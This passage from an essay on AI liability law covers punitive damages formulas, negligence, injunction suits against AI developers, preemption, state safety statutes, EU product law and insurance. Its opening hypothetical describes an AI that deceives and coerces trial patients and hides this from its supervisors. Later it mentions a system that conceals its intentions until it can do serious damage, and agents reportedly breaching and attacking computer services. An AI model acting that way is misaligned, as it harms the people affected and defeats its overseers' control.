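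Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The patients who fall ill can sue for their injuries. But the company risked much greater harm by releasing a system that would deceive its supervisors, and it was lucky that this came to light in a drug trial.

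He also wants strict liability, so that plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. Under current law they would have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that a decision not to build the system doesn't count as a precaution.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

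S = N × (c / C) × (e / E)

N is the expected loss from disasters too large to pay for, c is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C is the total of such damages across all the smaller cases. The last fraction measures how closely the injury is related to the disaster. e is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E is the average of e across all the injuries.

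If five of the ten cases score 1 and five score 0.2, E is 0.6. The first five would carry about $167 million each and the other five about $33 million each. Juries would add much more when a system had deceived its supervisors than when it had made an ordinary mistake.

### Will the smaller cases come?

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if disasters come without warning. Even when warnings are possible, their uncertainty raises the punitive damages needed. If there is a one in ten chance that any smaller case will arise, the punitive damages in those cases have to total $10 billion, or the developer will expect to pay only part of the $1 billion. If the chance is one in a hundred, they have to total $100 billion, which is the company's entire value, so the company is judgment-proof again.

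The formula can allow for this if C is the harm the developer should have expected. But Weil suggests estimating C from the harm the system actually did, which ignores the chance that it would have done none. Developers would then pay too little whenever warnings are rare.

Weil wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect warnings to be rare, and events in 2026 partly support him. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida's lawyers, in their September motion against OpenAI, listed a breach of Hugging Face by the company's agents, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. But an incident can be a clear warning without injuring anyone badly enough to support a large lawsuit. A system that hid its intentions until it could do serious damage would give no warning.

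Companies might also remove the warnings without reducing the danger. Weil acknowledges this risk, and his formula deals with part of it. If a developer prevents five of the ten cases without making a disaster less likely, N stays the same and the remaining five carry $200 million each. But a developer that prevents all ten pays nothing. A developer could also settle early, as Character Technologies and Google did with Megan Garcia, so that no jury decides how dangerous the system was.

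### What juries and the Constitution would allow

A jury would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and small disagreements about it could change the damages by billions of dollars. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cost $80 billion. If the jury believed an expert who put the chance at one in ten million, the figure would fall to $8 billion.

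Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of this kind, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. He says the jury should ask what the developer ought to have believed about the risk when it released the system, using tests of what the system can do and how likely it is to do it. He also thinks inaccurate estimates are acceptable as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. That last reply is less convincing, because bankruptcy limits what a developer loses from a high estimate, while the developer keeps the full benefit of a low one.

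The legal obstacles are more immediate. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks few plaintiffs harmed by AI could prove. The Supreme Court has also limited the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation. The justices wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process.

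In Weil's hypothetical clinical trial, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that the developer ran a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $2 billion. Split among the patients, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation. If courts capped punitive damages at nine times compensation, the patients would receive $90 million in total, or 4.5% of the $2 billion that Weil thinks the developer should face.

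A later tobacco case, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), creates another difficulty. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from an AI disaster would be in that group. Some precedents favor Weil. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm to the same victim.

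Weil argues that state courts could drop the recklessness requirement, though he thinks legislation is more likely. Either route would remove the first obstacle, but neither a state court nor a legislature can override the Supreme Court on due process. One of the Court's concerns is that companies should have fair notice of a penalty, so a legislature might reduce the problem by setting the amount in advance, as Illinois did for face scans.

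### What liability can't reach

Even with these reforms, liability would leave gaps, and Weil (2024) describes three in *The limits of liability*. Companies will do too little safety research unless somebody subsidises it, because a company that discovers a better method bears the cost while its rivals can copy the method for free. Courts also can't trace some harms to one developer. If a company publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading developer then cuts corners to stay ahead, nobody could realistically sue the first company for the result. Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability rules.

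Governments are the hardest actors to deter through liability. They are often immune from lawsuits, and paying damages out of public funds has little influence on officials, who respond more to political pressure. Liability would therefore do little to restrain a government's use of AI, or a laboratory it had taken over.

Another proposal, "shared residual liability", would make developers pay for each other's disasters. It appeared in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security. Each company would then gain from making its rivals safer, for example by sharing the tools it uses to control its models (Oxford Law Blogs 2025). This would help with the research problem, but it does little about losses too large for developers to pay. Five developers worth $100 billion each could pay at most $500 billion between them. In the $10 trillion example, that raises the expected bill from $10 million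 to $50 million, which is only 5% of the expected loss.

### Negligence and published safety frameworks

Weil's proposal would need new law, but developers can already be liable for carelessness. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a company that asks its model to write a sophisticated computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue under ordinary negligence law, arguing that the containment was inadequate. They could make a similar claim if the company released a model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal used it to write the worm, though courts disagree about when a company is liable for someone else's crime.

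Courts decide what counts as reasonable care partly by looking at what the rest of the industry does. Developers now publish frameworks that describe how they test for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models it has released and some it uses internally. California law requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). If most developers test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a company that skips the test will find it hard to convince a jury that it was careful, and even harder if it also ignored its own published promises.

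The weakness of this approach is that the companies write the standard. A company can make promises vague enough to be hard to break, and change any that become inconvenient. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting safety rules that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A judge might also accept a framework as proof of care without asking whether staff followed it, as judges did with employers' anti-discrimination policies.

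Van der Merwe and his co-authors think regulation should be the main way to control AI risk, with liability covering what regulation misses. One reason is that liability's effect on a company depends on how the company itself judges the risk. The developers most willing to release a dangerous model may be those that most underestimate the danger, and they will expect to pay the least in damages. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest that legislatures either require companies to investigate the risks or let them use such research as evidence of care, so that companies don't avoid putting evidence of danger in writing.

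Weil would put liability first because he doubts regulators know what to require. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system is safe, so a rule can only demand the best current practice. Strict liability would make it profitable for developers to find something better. He is right that this knowledge is missing, but its absence also makes N hard to estimate. Where a useful precaution is already known, such as keeping a dangerous model off the internet, a rule is simpler and doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first.

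### Suing before anyone is hurt

If damages would come too late, a plaintiff can ask a court to stop the work. In federal court, the plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is about to happen. A danger shared by everyone doesn't count. The dispute also has to be ripe, so it can't depend on events that may never occur. Even then, a judge will usually grant an injunction only if serious harm is likely. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster will probably fail these tests, however terrible the disaster.

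Tam Hunt sued OpenAI over risks to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety. He had spent two years working with Hawaii's legislators on AI rules, and wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he was "at the end of my rope". He argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. A federal judge disagreed and dismissed the case in 2025 for lack of standing, but allowed Hunt to rewrite four of his five claims (Midpage, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

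In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted executives' warnings about their own technology would now let someone sue in time to prevent a catastrophe.

Two months later, four nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. They avoided the federal rules by suing in state court under California's unfair competition law, which instead requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, while the US Supreme Court rejected one in a federal case the following year.

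The groups therefore have a better chance than Hunt of getting a hearing, but they are asking for far more than courts usually grant. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post on the complaint, lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, ranging from releasing systems that hack other people's computers to developing artificial general intelligence at all. The hacking claim looks strongest, because such incidents have already happened and breaking into computers is illegal. The groups also quote executives' warnings, which help to show that the companies could foresee a disaster, but these warnings are about AI in general and don't show that any particular model is likely to cause one.

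State attorneys general have an easier route, because consumer protection laws usually let them seek an injunction without showing an injury of their own. In September, Florida's lawyers asked the court for independent guardrails on new models and cited OpenAI's support for a slowdown to justify the request. They wrote that the company and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." A judge might still hesitate, because a company that supports a law binding all its rivals can reasonably object to an order that binds only itself. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

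### *Musk v. OpenAI*

In 2024 Elon Musk sued to change how OpenAI is run, without claiming that its products had hurt anyone. He had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, given it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business, and he wanted the court to undo that change. When he sued, he also owned a rival developer, xAI, so he stood to gain if OpenAI found it harder to raise money.

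Musk had a repeat player's money and an insider's knowledge, and his case got much further than Hunt's. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was also handling the social media cases, refused to block OpenAI's restructuring but offered an early trial. The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict, which left open whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

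In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a proposal to free its business from the nonprofit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. That October they allowed a revised restructuring in which the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and its authority over a safety committee. The attorneys general are the more likely cause of the change, because they could have gone to court to block the restructuring and could negotiate conditions for letting it proceed. Musk's suit probably added to the pressure by drawing attention to the issue and making internal emails public.

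### Who sues when there are no victims yet?

Specialist law firms that sue to prevent a disaster have no injured clients to represent and no damages to share, although California courts can make a losing defendant pay the lawyers' fees in some public interest cases. Weil's proposal would help by giving these firms a reason to investigate catastrophic risks. A lawyer who took a third of a $100 million award would earn about $33 million. But that lawyer would also have a reason to exaggerate the risk, and could settle for cash while the developer kept using the system.

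That leaves campaign groups and state attorneys general as the most likely repeat players. Matthew Platkin, the lawyer who filed the nonprofits' suit, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued Meta. The groups can keep suing for as long as donors fund them. Attorneys general have more bargaining power and don't need to find a victim, but they have elections to think about and could easily put harms that voters can already see ahead of a disaster that may never happen.

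### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026 without a court order. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It also introduced new monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

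OpenAI's second pause covered the training of its most capable models. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said that the pause came after Florida's filing and that training would resume only once additional safeguards were in place.

It is unclear whether the threat of lawsuits played a part. The spokesperson's remark links the second pause to Florida's case only in time, and "filing" could mean either the June suit or the September motion. The June suit could have made OpenAI more cautious. A company with suits pending also has good reason not to say that they influenced it, because plaintiffs could quote the admission.

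Still, the August pause followed a security failure, and OpenAI's condition for ending the second pause was better safeguards, not the end of a lawsuit. Anthropic would also have been liable for a disaster, but in August it argued that its guardrails made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios. The evidence points more to safety problems than to lawsuits as the main cause of the pauses. The Hugging Face breach was the kind of warning Weil hoped for, and OpenAI acted on it without a jury first setting damages for the risk.

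Pausing was also much faster than litigation. OpenAI had stopped work twice by mid-November, when Florida was still waiting for a ruling on its motion. But OpenAI set the terms itself and can relax its new monitoring rules later. A lawsuit could make those rules binding. Meta's settlement made binding some protections Meta had already given teenagers, and Florida or the eight other states suing OpenAI could ask for similar terms.

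Lawsuits can also make it riskier for companies to slow down together. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, while developers that agree to pause together may face claims under competition law. An order or statute binding all of them would avoid both problems.

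## 2025 to 2026: liability shields, new statutes and insurance

Congress can regulate every AI developer at once, but it can also block the lawsuits that developers fear. It did so for gun makers in 2005, and more narrowly for makers of vaccines and small aircraft. Since 2025, politicians have been arguing over whether AI developers should get similar protection, while insurers have been deciding how much of the remaining risk to cover.

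### Would federal law block injury claims?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a draft federal law to replace the state laws. A president can't repeal a state law, but a state may back down to avoid a dispute with the federal government. Colorado's governor signed a much narrower version of the state's AI law in May 2026 after federal litigation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. In July another firm, Wilson Sonsini, wrote that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's laws on catastrophic risk.

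The order did not affect the chatbot suits, which mostly rely on negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws that apply to every industry. A lawyer writing for Bloomberg Government pointed out that courts would keep hearing such claims even if the federal government pulled back on regulation.

Congress could stop these lawsuits, but whether a statute did so might depend on a few words of its text. The 1969 cigarette law prohibited certain state "requirements", and the Supreme Court held in Cipollone that these included damages awards. In 2002 the Court considered a boating law that displaced any state "law or regulation" and held that the phrase did not cover an injury claim over a missing propeller guard.

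| Federal measure | State laws written for AI | Ordinary injury claims | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in the House's 2025 budget bill | Mostly blocked | Probably survive | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to challenge in court | Survive | In force |
| House draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years if they target model development | Probably survive | Not law |
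| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | Unclear | Not law |

The House draft came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes it as preempting state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Negligence law doesn't target AI, so most injury suits should survive. But a developer could argue that a suit over how it trained a model is an attempt to regulate development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

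The Senate draft offers more in exchange for overriding state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether an injured person could sue over a breach of the duty. If only the government could enforce the duty and the bill also displaced state negligence claims, victims would be worse off than they are now.

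Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, when any bill that hasn't passed will lapse. Their win probably ends the chances of a law that displaces state rules without replacing them. A trade like the one in the Senate draft is more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The shield OpenAI supported and then disowned

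The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing, without meaningful human intervention, something that would be a crime if a person did it.

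A developer would not have been liable for such a disaster if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by letting a federal agency test its models. The largest developers were already doing much of this, so they would have had to change little to qualify.

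In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, the shield would have cut a merely careless developer's expected bill from $10 million to zero. The developer would still have been liable for an accident that killed 99 people and did less than $1 billion of damage. The shield would have blocked only claims under Illinois law, but other states could have copied it.

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI testified in support of it in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a rival bill, which would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

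In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to testimony quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the company said it had supported the bill as a step towards consistent safety rules and had not commented on the shield. That explanation is hard to accept, because the bill required developers to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the shield.

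The liability shield bill never left committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a successor to the bill Anthropic had supported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law requires independent safety audits but gives private plaintiffs no right to sue over violations.

### Bills that would extend liability

The most ambitious federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings, and states could still pass stronger laws. Congress has not passed the bill.

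Illinois legislators proposed something similar in the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, which would also make a company that substantially changes someone else's AI system liable as its developer.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closer to the strict liability that Gabriel Weil wants. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that the bill would have made a developer liable when its model injured someone who wasn't using it, if the same conduct by a human would count as negligent or intentional. This would have helped the victims of an escaped computer worm, for example, but not a teenager harmed by a chatbot he was using.

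### Safety laws as a source of evidence

California already requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Similar requirements take effect in New York in 2027 and in Illinois in 2028. The laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
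|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

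The penalties are too small to deter much. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. An early version of New York's law had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The laws may matter more in negligence suits brought by injured people. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't change existing rights and remedies, and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has a nearly identical clause. An injured person can't sue under either law when a developer breaches its framework, but can still sue for negligence and use the breach as evidence.

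In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the law aimed to prevent that kind of injury. A victim of a cyberattack by an escaped model could argue that SB 53 had that aim. A developer would answer that the law is about transparency, and no court has settled the point. The plaintiff's argument would be much weaker in a case like the Raines', because the framework SB 53 requires covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

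Developers also have to create and keep documents that plaintiffs could request in discovery. They must report serious incidents to the state, give it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. The public can't get the incident reports through a records request, but that exemption doesn't automatically protect the developer's own copies in a lawsuit. Leaving a serious incident out of the reports is illegal, so AI developers have less control over what they put in writing than General Motors had when it could tell its staff to avoid the word "defect".

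SB 53 also makes it harder for developers to weaken their frameworks quietly, because they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer followed its own rules, but a developer with weak rules could still pass.

### Europe's new product law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that a developer's fault had caused an injury. Member states and the European Parliament could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU still has a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

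It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The manufacturer is strictly liable for defects. Victims can use it to claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after release if it came from an update, or from the lack of a security update the manufacturer could have supplied.

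The disclosure rules are a large change because European courts generally offer nothing as broad as American discovery. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

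Courts must also presume a defect, or a causal link, when the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If an AI system gave a patient the wrong dose and nobody could trace the error through the model, the patient would still have to show that a defect probably caused the injury, but not how the model failed. The manufacturer could then try to prove otherwise.

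The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so a single verdict will rarely deter a large developer. The directive's effect will depend on consumer organisations, which can sue on behalf of groups of people under a separate EU law and could become Europe's repeat players. In most countries, manufacturers can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might matter a lot for AI, since developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

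### Can developers buy insurance?

Insurance could encourage developers to take more care if doing so lowered their premiums. In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2024), Amir, Chriki and Omer make this argument for AI legal services, where a small company's mistakes could cost its users far more than the company owns. They propose premiums and deductibles that depend on how well the system performs.

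Many insurers have excluded AI instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W.R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business that loses its cover may stop using AI for dangerous tasks or ask the developer to accept the risk.

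Some specialist insurers do consider safety when setting premiums. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling similar cover in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. But these policies cover only limited business losses. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle with authors.

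Insurers struggle with AI partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is

10,000 × 1% × $1 million = $100 million

An insurer with $1 billion might face expected losses of $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million, which the insurer would survive. If they all come from a fault in one model, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, which it would not survive.

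When insurers withdraw, a developer has to pay claims itself, which preserves its incentive to be careful up to the value of its assets. Victims may go unpaid once claims exceed that amount.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cap the industry's liability and guarantee some compensation. Today the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $158 million for each of their reactors. With about 95 reactors, the total is

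$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion

Above that amount, operators owe at most a small surcharge, and Congress decides whether to provide more. After a serious accident, operators also give up some legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

Compulsory insurance would help people injured by AI, and shared payments would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But with five developers, each would have to contribute $3.1 billion to match the nuclear total, and the combined fund would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster. A cap on liability would also remove any financial reason to prevent losses above it. A federal regulator licenses and inspects every nuclear reactor, so reactor safety has never depended on the Price-Anderson Act alone.

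### The case against regulating by lawsuit

The free-market R Street Institute argues in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* that courts are the wrong place to make rules for AI. It says that the technology has changed by the time a precedent emerges, that different courts reach different answers, and that only the largest companies can afford years of litigation. It adds that an AI product may involve several companies, none of which can predict how a court will divide the blame.

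The record supports much of this. Two San Francisco judges disagreed about fair use within two days of each other, the families suing OpenAI still don't know whether the law supports them, and ROSS closed years before an appeals court ruled on its case. R Street is less convincing on cost. It says lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar, whereas RAND's figures for asbestos come to 58 cents and Polinsky and Shavell estimate about 50.

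R Street also objects that litigation hides information in confidential settlements. It often does, but lawsuits also exposed what tobacco and asbestos companies knew about the dangers of their products, after the market had failed to do so for decades.

R Street would rely on industry standards, voluntary certification, disclosure and existing law, and courts would enforce the standards once they exist. No federal statute yet sets a general safety standard for AI models, and developers can decline to join voluntary schemes. AI Frontiers shares many of R Street's doubts about judges and state governments but concludes that lawsuits will probably be the default until Congress acts.

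The case for limiting lawsuits would be stronger if Congress put something in their place. When it protected vaccine makers, it gave families a compensation fund, and a federal agency already had to approve each vaccine. When it protected gun makers, there was no compensation fund and no federal agency had to approve each gun.
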